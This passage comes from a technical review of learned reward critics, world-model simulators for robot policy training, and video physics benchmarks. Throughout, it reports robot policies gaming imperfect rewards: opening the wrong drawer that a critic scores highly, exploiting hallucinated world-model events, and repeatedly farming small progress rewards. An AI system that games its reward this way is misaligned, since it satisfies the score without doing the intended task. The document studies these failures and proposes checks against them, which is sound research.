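The researchers' repair, Demo2Reward, changes the critic's instructions and leaves its weights alone. A second VLM receives the current instructions, a demonstration and some of the critic's mistakes, and proposes a rewrite. The program keeps the rewrite if it improves this objective:

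objective = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips recognized

Instructions that make the critic always answer "no" score 1.00, and perfect instructions score 1.01. The search can easily get stuck on instructions of the first kind, so the researchers ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

For Assemble-Nut, the new instructions required the nut to be fully seated on the peg with no visible gap. False rewards fell from 5.3% to zero, and the critic recognized 14.9% of clips showing the finished task, up from 0.6%. That share is still low, but a policy can learn from rare rewards as long as they come from the right behavior. These figures come from the same three demonstrations used to guide the search, so they don't show how well the critic would do on new footage.

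Policy training is a better test. On simulated tasks, Demo2Reward improved success rates by up to 40% over the original instructions. On the real lid-and-pot task, it did about as well as the hand-written rule and 20% better than the original instructions after about 100 attempts. The critic gave one reward at the end of each attempt in these experiments, so they don't exactly repeat the experiment that failed.

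Some of the new instructions are strange. One calls a blue stick red, and an alternative version for closing a box requires the box to be off the table, which isn't part of the task. The search kept whatever wording matched the labels on a few demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such instructions could fail if the scene looks different during training.

### Success and the wrong drawer rise together

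A developer who measured true success would notice the Assemble-Nut failure immediately. Luo and colleagues found one that this measurement misses.

In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimeters. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further and doesn't open the middle one. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

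The researchers trained this policy separately on several rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run. The critics received eight frames of each attempt. For comparison, other runs based the reward on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The simulator also measured the outcomes, independently of the critics. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
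|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The 1.6-point rise under the true signal is within the margin of error. Every run on a learned critic, including three repeat Robometer runs, increased wrong-object failures. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same throughout, so the critics caused the difference.

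Robometer's published recipe combines its progress estimates with a success detector that ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the detector fired on 89% of failures involving the wrong object and only 73% of successes.

RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures the same average score as successes. Scoring them as its training rubric suggests might not have stopped training from favoring the wrong object. The prompt used to check RoboReward's training labels lists a wrong object as an example of an error that merits a 3. If every success had scored 5, every wrong drawer 3 and every other failure 1, the starting policy would have averaged about 2. Choosing the wrong drawer would still have scored above average, so training would still have favored it at first.

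The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm and cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true signal, though 120 trials are too few to be sure of either gain.

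### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, a developer would normally check that the critic separates successes from failures. Robometer passes this check because its overall AUC is 0.850, but its AUC is only 0.539 between successes and wrong-object failures.

The other usual check is whether success rises during training, and it did. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures, and 0.32 over all attempts. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above the overall average, so both became more common, as the reweighting formula predicts.

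Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to test whether Robometer uses the name of the drawer. With "pick up the cup", scores for opening either drawer fell to about 0.01, so the critic does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", the ranking should have reversed, but videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher (0.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (0.60). RoboReward-8B failed the same test.

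Stronger optimization eventually makes the problem visible as a rising score and falling success, which developers usually watch for. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, and GRPO trained it to pick the ones Robometer scored highest. Out of 64 attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in another, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Training in the main experiment stopped well before that point.

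### A prediction made in advance

Luo and colleagues also predicted the outcome of a second task before training, because an explanation found afterward is easy to fit to the results. The robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly picks a cube by its position, not its color. If it learns to prefer one position, it stacks whichever cube is there, so stacking the decoy more often means stacking the target less often.

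These are Robometer's average scores for the starting policy's stacks when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target:

| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Stacking the right cube adds at most 0.06 to Robometer's score, while taking a cube from the second position adds at least 0.15. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks when the decoy was in the second position, but not when the target was there. They also predicted no increase in a third setup, where the target was in the first position but the decoy was sometimes blue. Robometer scored blue stacks so low that the first position scored higher overall.

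All three predictions were correct. With the near-red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two setups, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success rates reached 88% and 84%.

The successful setup, which reached 88%, differed from the failed one only in that the two cubes had swapped places. Robometer's bias toward one position happened to favor the correct cube, so a developer who tested only that arrangement would have wrongly concluded that Robometer could identify the correct cube.

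### A check before training and a repair

The same reasoning gives a check that a developer can run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the critic.
4. Reject the critic if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

This check takes 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. Its predictions were correct in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. On footage of the real robot, the check also flagged Robometer, which gave average scores of 0.59 to the starting policy's wrong-object failures and 0.34 to its successes.

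The last step, choosing what to compare a failure's score with, takes some judgment. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the overall average. In stacking, the scores of decoy stacks should be compared with those of target stacks. Using the overall average there would have led the researchers to wrongly reject Robometer in the setup that reached 88%, where decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average attempt 0.34. The check also covers only failures that someone has defined.

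Training more gently doesn't fix a critic that fails the check, because wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint. Subtracting the critic's score for the wrong instruction doesn't help either, because Robometer's score barely depends on which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues instead changed the frames that the critic receives. After each simulated attempt, their program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the frames again, and has Robometer score the new frames. If the instruction named a different drawer and the robot opened only the upper one, the new frames show the robot's arm moving while the upper drawer stays where it was.

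This reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as the true signal did. Decoy stacks disappeared in the stacking setup that had gone wrong, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical robot.

To check whether rendering the frames again had helped by itself, perhaps by slightly changing the picture, the team rendered them again without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures increased as before. The team also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimeter. Nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld their reward, and successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

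The repair works only where software can reset the scene, so it can't be used to train a real robot. It also removes side effects from the frames. A robot that knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer would not be penalized, because the program would stand the glass up again before scoring.

### The look of progress and part of the task

Policies trained on Robometer learned something about opening the middle drawer, since success rose in every run of the main experiment, but much of what they learned was to open any drawer. About half of the additional successes also involved pulling the upper drawer further open. Over eight runs, the share of attempts that opened only the middle drawer rose by 4.8 points, and the share that opened both rose by 5.1. With the true signal, the increases were 10.8 and 3.7 points.

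Robometer's scores suggest that a critic can teach a policy to avoid the wrong object if that object looks different enough from the right one. Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, and it gave stacks of the blue decoy only 0.12 to 0.17, about as little as attempts that stacked nothing. It had trouble distinguishing two similar reds, and drawers that differ mainly in position. Liang and colleagues reported that a policy trained on Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object, perhaps because the critic could tell the objects apart.

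How often this happens in practice is still unclear. Luo and colleagues studied only two tasks, using small single-task policies and one to eight runs per reward, and they chose scenes with a tempting wrong object. Training would have less to amplify in a general-purpose policy that rarely reaches for the wrong object. To improve the critics themselves, they propose training on videos in which a robot does the right thing to the wrong object in the same scene. Robometer's random pairs seldom provide such examples.

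## Training robot policies inside learned video simulators

A real robot can make only so many attempts in a day, and someone usually has to reset the scene after each one. Conventional simulators are faster, but towels, loose snacks and flexible handles are hard to program. Several groups therefore let the policy practice inside a world model trained on footage of the robot. The loop works like this:

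1. The policy receives a recorded frame and an instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate".
2. It outputs a short run of actions, often eight.
3. The world model generates the frames that should follow from those actions.
4. The policy picks its next actions from the generated frames, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.
5. A critic scores the generated video.
6. The training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

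In this loop, both the video and its score can be wrong. Suppose the world model shows a banana rising with a gripper that never closed, then reaching the plate. The critic can reward that attempt even though it has read the video correctly. The critic can also score an accurate video of a failure as a success. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for training them.

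### A box that jumped into the hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Their world model was first trained on 16.5 hours of footage of the robot handling objects without a set task. The critic, a small network trained on human labels, judged whether a frame looked like part of a demonstration of the task. The policy was trained only in generated video, with no demonstrations to imitate.

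The policy earned reward in two ways without grasping anything. In one, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into it. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it. The box may have jumped because a hand in that pose was usually holding a box in the training footage, so the world model generated the box in the hand.

The team then ran these policies on the real robot, where the tricks couldn't work, and trained the world model further on the resulting footage. They did this seven times, collecting 4.4 hours of footage in all, and trained a new critic each time. In the corrected rollouts that the paper shows, the box no longer moves by itself. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, and a policy trained to imitate demonstrations lifted it in 7 of 10. The trials therefore show that a policy trained in generated video can work on a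 real robot, but not that it works better than one trained by imitation.

The same team also trained policies entirely in a much smaller world model. When simulating a four-legged robot pushing a cube into a soccer goal, this model violated object permanence by making cubes appear throughout the video. Policies trained in it failed all ten real-world attempts on each of three tasks, though the model was also less accurate in other ways.

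The other failure, which needed no impossible event, occurred on the cube task. The critic gave a large reward for reaching the goal and a small one for earlier progress. When the team used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with short attempts in the large world model, the policy learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting the small reward each time.

### Shorter predictions and newer footage

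*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as a systematic mismatch between generated and real outcomes. The paper gives two reasons why hallucination gets worse. Each generated frame becomes input for the next, so small errors grow. The policy also changes during training, so it starts to choose actions that are rare in the world model's data.

WoVR has a safeguard for each problem. Some attempts start from real frames recorded shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, so the world model doesn't have to generate the earlier steps. Partway through training, the improved policy also makes 1,000 attempts outside the world model, and the world model learns from them.

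The researchers tested the safeguards on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks in a conventional simulator, which they used in place of the real world. The table shows average success on two groups of ten tasks.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 50.0 |
| No newer footage (1,500 attempts by the original policy) | 75.8 |
| No newer footage (2,500 attempts by the original policy) | 77.5 |
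| No starts near the point of failure | 79.7 |
| Full method (1,500 original attempts and 1,000 newer ones) | 82.5 |

Removing either safeguard reduced performance by only three to five points when the amount of footage stayed the same. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on either one alone, perhaps because the world model was already fairly stable. For example, it always receives the first real frame as a reference, which reduces drift.

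The training curves show why the newer footage is still worth collecting. Before the update, the policy's success kept rising inside the world model but lagged outside it, so a developer who followed only the generated videos would have overestimated the policy. The two curves moved closer together after the update.

WoVR raised average success on two real robot arms, from 51.1% to 80.0% on one and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other. WMPO, an earlier method without these safeguards, reached 64.5% and 18.9%. Because WMPO also uses a different world model, the real trials can't show how much the safeguards contributed.

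### Detecting invented events

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, published in September, tried to detect unreliable footage and reduce its reward. They had a world model generate video from recorded actions and compared the result with what the camera had recorded. From these comparisons, a network learned to give each eight-frame piece of generated video a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. During training, the reward becomes

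adjusted reward = (1 − α × H) × reward

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments used an α of 0.3, so even a success with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward, while an honest failure gets nothing. GRPO can cancel the penalty completely. If a group of eight attempts contains one success and it is invented, dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same advantage whether its reward is 0.7 or 1. The penalty helps only when the group also contains a more credible success.

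This may be one reason for the mixed results on LIBERO:

| Group of tasks | Success without the detector (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 64.0 | 61.6 |

The paper also compares HaWMPO with a version of WoVR that leaves out the newer footage, but that version's scores are identical to those in the middle column, so they add no evidence. Setting α to 1 raised the Goal result to 66.2%, but that figure is optimistic because the penalty was chosen by its success on the test tasks. On a real humanoid, HaWMPO's policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR's in 29 and the original policy in 27. The three-trial gap between HaWMPO and WoVR could easily be chance.

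In a small test on 50 human-labeled pieces of video, the detector separated hallucinated from faithful ones well, with an AUC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality had an AUC of 0.31, well below chance, so the hallucinated pieces tended to score higher on it than the faithful ones. Image quality nevertheless makes up a quarter of the score that Chen and colleagues trained the detector to predict.

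Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, check for invented successes by having the world model generate a second video of each attempt the critic accepts, using the same actions but different random noise. If the critic rejects the second video, they discard the attempt. This check raised average success on LIBERO from 49.4% to 52.3% with one version of the world model and from 54.5% to 57.1% with another. The gains were largest on long tasks, where errors have more time to build up.

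A replay can expose only errors that change with the noise. If a world model puts a box into the hand every time the hand takes a lifting pose, the original video and the replay will both show a success. Amigo and colleagues measured the spread among eight predictions of the same actions and divided it by the predictions' error. The ratio was 0.67 for their large world model and 0.28 for the small one, so predictions can agree with one another and still be wrong.

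### How often the critic is wrong

The critic in *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that judges whether the robot completed its task. On 40 attempts that the team had labeled, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. The team then accepted an attempt only when the probability of a "yes" answer was above 0.8, and reports that this substantially reduced accepted failures.

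A strict threshold also rejects some real successes, but the world model can easily generate more. Accepting a failure does more damage in VLAW because the policy learns to imitate it. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) likewise found that rewarding failures harms learning more than failing to reward successes.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the replay check, tested two critics on many more attempts, about 10,000 per group of LIBERO tasks. Precision is the percentage of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the percentage of successful attempts that the critic accepted. The table shows both for an easy group and a hard one.

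| Critic | Object, precision | Object, recall | Goal, precision | Goal, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 90.6 | 91.8 | 61.1 | 24.5 |
| Robometer | 94.3 | 94.8 | 27.5 | 8.9 |

Both critics were reliable on one group and poor on the other, even though both groups used the same robot and simulator. The videos came from LIBERO's own simulator, where a box can't jump into a hand, so these figures don't measure how well the critics handle invented events.

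They are also an imperfect guide to training. On the Goal tasks, nearly three-quarters of the attempts that Robometer accepted were failures, yet training on its judgments raised success by 9.6 points in one world model and by 1.0 point in another.

The same study varied the critic and the world model separately, and both affected the success rate. In a world model trained without footage of the test tasks, and without the replay check, average success rose from 43.4% to 49.4% with Qwen3-VL as the critic and to 50.6% with Robometer. It fell to 31.7% with a classifier trained on only ten demonstrations per group of tasks. With Qwen3-VL and the replay check, success was 52.3% in that world model and 66.0% in one that had also learned from 500 attempts at each group of tasks.

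In real-world trials, a policy that started with three demonstrations of each task improved from 60 to 86 successes out of 120 after training in a world model whose training data included no footage of those tasks.

### Why some errors remain

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, examines whether an imperfect world model can still be safe to train in. It defines a world model as exploitable for a task if there are two policies where the first earns more reward than the second in reality but less in the model.

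The main theorem says that such a pair always exists under three conditions:

- The policies under consideration include every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of at least one of them.
- Some policies earn more than others, both in reality and in the model.
- The model doesn't rank all the policies exactly as reality does.

The last condition does not by itself imply the conclusion, because a model could also differ from reality by treating two policies as equal when one is better. The theorem rules out models that make only this milder kind of mistake.

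The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the reward in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it are the misranked pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rewards always rise and fall together, and the model ranks every policy correctly.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. It also assumes a correct reward, so any mistakes by the critic are an additional source of error. The result holds even among near-optimal policies, so a developer can't avoid it by excluding bad ones. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find a misranked pair, or that the difference will be large enough to matter.

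A second theorem limits the size of the damage when the policy plans only a short way ahead. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the model can't cause a reversal larger than ε as long as the planning horizon is at most

H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

Here δ is the model's largest error in predicting what follows any action in any situation, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). The horizon is roughly the number of future steps that count toward the policy's reward. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps, about nine times as long.

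The guarantee depends on the model's worst error, not its average error. A model that is right almost everywhere but in one pose always makes a box jump into the hand has a δ of 1 and a safe horizon of two steps.

### What fresh footage can fix

Training a world model on real footage of a policy's attempts can remove many of the false successes it generates. Guo and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from 50 real interactions with objects in their world model and compared the outcomes. A version trained further only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 real failures as successes. After training on the policy's own attempts, including its failures, the model made this error only once, but it showed four of the 30 real successes as failures, up from two.

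The policy's average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds of collecting attempts and training on real and generated video. A policy trained only on successful real attempts, drawn from the same number of attempts, reached 75.2%.

The most useful footage comes from the current policy. In WoVR, footage of 1,000 more attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points to the success rate, while footage of 1,000 attempts by the improved policy added 6.7.

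However, this footage covers only what the policy has done so far. When training resumes, the policy can find new errors in the corrected model, and the first theorem implies that the model will still misrank some pairs of policies unless it ranks every policy correctly. The humanoid project went through seven rounds and collected the most footage in the fifth, which suggests that the early corrections weren't enough. The model therefore needs fresh footage repeatedly, though each round may leave errors that are smaller or harder to find.

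New footage also doesn't improve a critic that isn't retrained on it. Suppose a critic accepts 68% of videos that show a success and 44% of those that show a failure, as VLAW's did before the stricter threshold. A real failure would earn a reward about 58% of the time with the world model that invented 11 successes in 20 failures, and 46% of the time with the corrected world model. With the corrected model, almost all of these mistaken rewards would come from the critic accepting an accurate video of a failure. These rates come from small, separate samples, so the calculation is only an illustration.

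A policy trained on Robometer could open the wrong drawer even if the world model were perfect, because a video of that drawer opening would be physically correct.

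## Benchmarks of what trained models know about the world

After training on a critic's score, a generator may do better on a benchmark because it learned some physics, or because the benchmark rewards the same surface cues as the critic. Which explanation is more likely depends on whether the benchmark compares the videos with recordings of real events or uses a VLM's ratings. Researchers can also test for learned physics by changing the cause of an event and measuring whether the effect changes with it, or by giving the trained model a task that its reward didn't cover.

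### Recordings of real experiments

Physics-IQ, the benchmark behind most of the results on predictive critics, consists of videos of 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Motamed, Culp and colleagues staged the experiments for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* and filmed each one twice with three fixed cameras. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or just the last frame of those three seconds, and produces the next five seconds.

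A program then marks every pixel that changes enough between frames as moving, and compares the generated clip with the recording:

overlap = pixels that move in both clips / pixels that move in either clip

If 100 pixels move in the recording, 80 in the generated clip and 60 in both, then 120 move in at least one, and the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. The benchmark calculates this overlap once for the whole clip, once frame by frame, and once with more weight on pixels that move often. A fourth measure compares the pixels' brightness and color directly.

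Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the benchmark uses a second take of each event as the standard for generated clips. Two takes of the same event overlap by 0.678 on average over the whole clip. A generated clip scores 100 if it matches the first take as well as the second take does. Of the eight generators tested, VideoPoet scored highest at 29.5 and Sora lowest at 10.0.

Human judgments moderately supported the Physics-IQ ranking. People preferred a generated clip to the real one in only 3 of 200 comparisons. When they compared two generators, they chose the one with the higher score 67 times out of 100.

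The paper's best-known finding is that visual realism and physical understanding are largely unrelated. The team measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos, one real and one generated, and asking it to identify the generated one. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time on Sora's clips, little better than guessing. Sora was the most realistic generator by this measure, but it had the worst physics score. Across all eight generators, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which wasn't statistically significant.

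Sora shows that a generator can make realistic-looking videos and still score badly on Physics-IQ. The evidence that realism and score are unrelated across generators is weaker. Eight generators are too few to rule out a fairly strong link, and without Sora the correlation between the two is about +0.2. Sora also tended to cut to a new shot, which Physics-IQ counts as motion in the wrong place. Motamed, Culp and colleagues expected its score to rise substantially if it kept the camera still.

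Physics-IQ compares generated clips with a real recording, so training on a VLM's scores can't raise a model's Physics-IQ score just by producing clips that another VLM rates highly. However, the comparison can penalize correct physics. If a dropped block tumbles left in the recording, a clip in which it tumbles right loses points even if both are possible.

### An audit of Physics-IQ

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found three sources of error in the Physics-IQ benchmark, which together affected more than half of its 198 test videos.

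In 69 videos, the prompt was wrong or unclear. One described a tennis ball rolling toward a rubber duck without giving its speed, and a generator lost points because its ball stopped too early. In 59 videos, the recording contained motion unrelated to the experiment, such as the movement of the tool that releases a falling object, which no generator could predict. The scoring formula also gave some experiments more weight than others, because it averaged over all the videos before dividing by the natural variation between takes.

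The team rewrote the prompts, froze the irrelevant parts of the recordings, and scored each video against the variation between its own two takes. The table shows how six generators did before and after these changes.

| Generator | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
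| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Four of the 15 pairs of generators swapped places. Wan 2.2 lost the lead partly because it had gained the most from the irrelevant motion. The new formula did not change the ranking.

The new prompts doubled Sora 2's score, from 12.7 to 25.3 on the original scale, largely because the camera moved less. New wording can't have doubled the model's knowledge of physics, so the old score partly measured how well the model followed camera instructions.

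Sora 2's score also fell over time. With the original prompts, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, which would have put it first, but 13.5 that December and 12.7 the following April. The October score comes from a single run, but the drop is far larger than the variation between runs in April. A commercial service can evidently change under the same name, so a fair comparison of a generator before and after training has to test both versions at about the same time.

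Developers now also optimize for Physics-IQ, which can weaken it as a test. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gives a generator extra internal tokens that carry V-JEPA's forecast of the scene. In one test, the researchers trained on videos from the center camera and evaluated on the left and right cameras' views of the same physical experiments. Their method scored 51.2, versus 41.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, but both generators had already trained on the outcomes from another angle.

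The paper's main experiments are better evidence because their training data excluded Physics-IQ videos. In these experiments, the method raised Cosmos3-Nano's score from 37.3 to 43.6. The highest score was 52.1, achieved when the method selected the best of ten attempts by a generator that had received several frames of video. That is still only about half of what a second take would score.

A benchmark can also do without a matching recording, as Principia does by comparing two objects in the same generated scene.

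### Grading by another model

Nobody can film every event that a user might request, so broader benchmarks rely on VLM judges. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has 350 prompts covering areas such as driving and robotics. A video can earn three points for following the instruction, one for each of five physical laws it doesn't violate, and two for visual quality. People assigned 67,000 labels to videos from 14 generators, and the team trained a two-billion-parameter VLM to predict those labels.

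Across all 14 generators, the published average human scores for frame quality and physics have a correlation of about 0.90, which complicates the finding that realism and physics are unrelated. The better generators may be better at both, or people may have marked down the physics of ugly clips. Li, Fang and colleagues point out that Luma's frames looked better than Mochi's, although the two had almost identical physics scores (4.13 and 4.14 out of 5).

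*VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Li and colleagues used to test generators trained on IsoVRBench's edited pairs, breaks judgments into narrow questions. For mechanics, GPT-4o reads the prompt and describes what should be visible if the physics is right. This description is fixed, so the test is the same for every generator. A VLM then answers yes-or-no questions about each video. For a video of someone eating, it might answer whether the food got smaller after a bite. To check whether objects vanish or multiply, the benchmark uses an object detector to count them in every frame, though a still video would easily pass this check.

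Zheng and colleagues also found that generators did fairly well on physics when a language model had expanded their prompts. They suggest the main difficulty may be matching the text, not physics. But an expanded prompt may describe the outcome, so that the generator only has to illustrate it. The prompts in Physics-IQ Verified describe the setup and what starts the event, but not the result.

Grading a generator with a VLM becomes circular when the generator was trained on scores from a similar VLM. For example, both VLMs might catch errors visible in a single frame but miss those visible only across frames.

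| Kind of clip | Before training | After training | Both VLMs accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 35% | Yes |
| Error visible in one frame | 50% | 15% | No |
| Error visible only across frames | 20% | 50% | Yes |

The benchmark score rises from 50% to 85%, but the share of correct clips rises only from 30% to 35%. The grader is a different model that wasn't used in training, but it still gives the generator credit for clips with errors it can't detect. Similarly, VideoReward gave its best motion-quality score to a generator whose videos had almost stopped moving.

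Both benchmarks' developers defend their judges by showing that the judges agree with people. WorldModelBench's judge gave each of the 14 generators an average score within 7% of the one people gave, though it scored 13 of them higher than people did. Zheng and colleagues compared how often each generator won according to people and to VBench-2.0, and report close agreement on all 18 dimensions.

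This evidence supports using the judges to rank ordinary generators, but gives much less support for using them to judge individual clips. Zheng and colleagues compared only four generators, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking exactly. IsoVRBench also found that knowing only which generators made the videos is enough to predict most human choices on VBench-2.0.

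WorldModelBench's judge had an error rate of 24% to 30% on physics, depending on whether it reasoned before answering, compared with 36% or more for GPT-4o. People had marked more than 80% of the physics criteria as satisfied, so if the error rate counts each law separately, a judge that always answered "no violation" could have had an error rate below 20%.

A judge's rate of agreement with people, measured before training, can be wrong afterward, just as a critic's AUC can. In the invented example, the share of clips the grader judges correctly falls from 80% to 50%. To support a claim about a trained generator, researchers would have to compare the judge with people again on that generator's videos.

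Li, Fang and colleagues also used their judge as a reward. They calculated how small changes to a video would alter the judge's answers, and used the results to adjust the generator OpenSora. Their sample videos flicker less and match the prompt more closely.

Setting the right answers in advance can make grading less subjective. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) does this for 436 test cases with five to seven questions each, but a VLM answering them can still misperceive the video. Agreement between different kinds of benchmark is more convincing. The Physical Registry method raised both scores on filmed experiments and the WorldModelBench judge's physics scores, for all four generators tested. A flaw in the judge can't explain the improvement on filmed experiments.

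### Shaking the ceiling

A generator might match a recording by imitating typical motion. Changing the cause of an event makes this harder, because the correct motion changes too. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of change in a scene where a lamp hangs from a ceiling during an earthquake.

They fine-tuned six image-to-video generators on 5,206 rendered videos of such lamps. The training used no critic and no penalty for breaking a law, only the usual objective of recovering a clip from noise. Each generator received a picture of the lamp and a record of the ceiling's movement. The lamp's angle θ should then obey

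θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″ / L) cos θ

Here ω is the lamp's natural rate of swinging, ζ is the damping, u is the ceiling's position, and L is the lamp's effective length. Each mark (′) stands for a rate of change, so u″ is the ceiling's acceleration.

A generator could get a low average error by reproducing only the largest part of the swing, so the researchers tested three features of the motion separately.

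| Feature | Correct behavior | Generators that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | The lamp swings most when the shaking is close to its natural rate | 6 of 6 |
| Arc | The lamp rises at both ends of its swing, because its rod has a fixed length | 5 of 6 |
| Softening | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 5 of 6 after two seconds of motion, 1 of 6 from a single frame |

Softening is the most surprising success. The time for one swing is approximately

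T = T₀ × (1 + θ₀² / 16)

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ₀ is the widest angle in radians. A 60-degree swing takes about 7% longer than a 10-degree one. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, so ignoring it would have cost the generators little.

The team also halved, replaced or stopped the shaking midway through a clip. A generator replaying a familiar swing would have continued as before. The best generator, Wan, followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. Four others followed it in 53 to 63 cases, and the weakest, SANA, in 27. In another test, the team gave the generators a false length for the lamp. The lamp still swung at nearly the rate its appearance implied, so the generators had learned to infer the rate from the picture.

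Some failures came from getting the starting conditions wrong. Given a single picture of a lamp about to be released from 60 degrees, Hunyuan generated a video in which the lamp stayed frozen in the air. Given two seconds of video of a real lamp swinging and ending in the same position, it generated a proper swing, and wide swings took longer, as they should. Hunyuan had the second-lowest error on the main test, so an average error would not have revealed the frozen lamp.

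Two smaller models trained from scratch had about half Wan's error on familiar scenes. But they lost the lamp's shape when it started at an unfamiliar angle, and merged three lamps into one. Brief events were also difficult. In a separate test with a block rocking on the floor, the model reproduced at most 31% of the speed the block should lose at each impact.

These are simple rendered scenes, and none of the generators produced a normal swing before fine-tuning. The study therefore shows what generators can learn from correct examples rather than what they already know. Its tests would still suit generators trained with critics, because a video of a sharp but motionless lamp would fail them. A test can also change the cause through wording. PhysicsLENS, for example, described a tape dispenser as very heavy, but most of its plausible clips did not reflect such properties.

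### Shortcuts under a correct reward

Better critics would remove errors from the reward, but a model can earn even a correct reward without learning the general skill it was meant to teach. Two studies tested this with VLMs, using rewards from a physics engine or an answer key, so a critic's mistakes can't explain the results.

Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of small block towers. In one task, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In the others, it chose how far to move a misplaced block. If the resulting tower was stable, the reward was

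reward = 20 × exp(−d²)

where d is the distance from the ideal position. A perfect move therefore earned 20 points. GRPO compared 16 answers to each picture.

Each row of the table shows a model trained on one task and tested on all four. The maximum score is 1 for judging stability and 20 for the other tasks.

| Trained to | Judge stability | Center the top block | Center a block on the floor | Lift a block onto the tower |
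|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.94 | 10.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Center the top block | 0.79 | 20.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Center a block on the floor | 0.50 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
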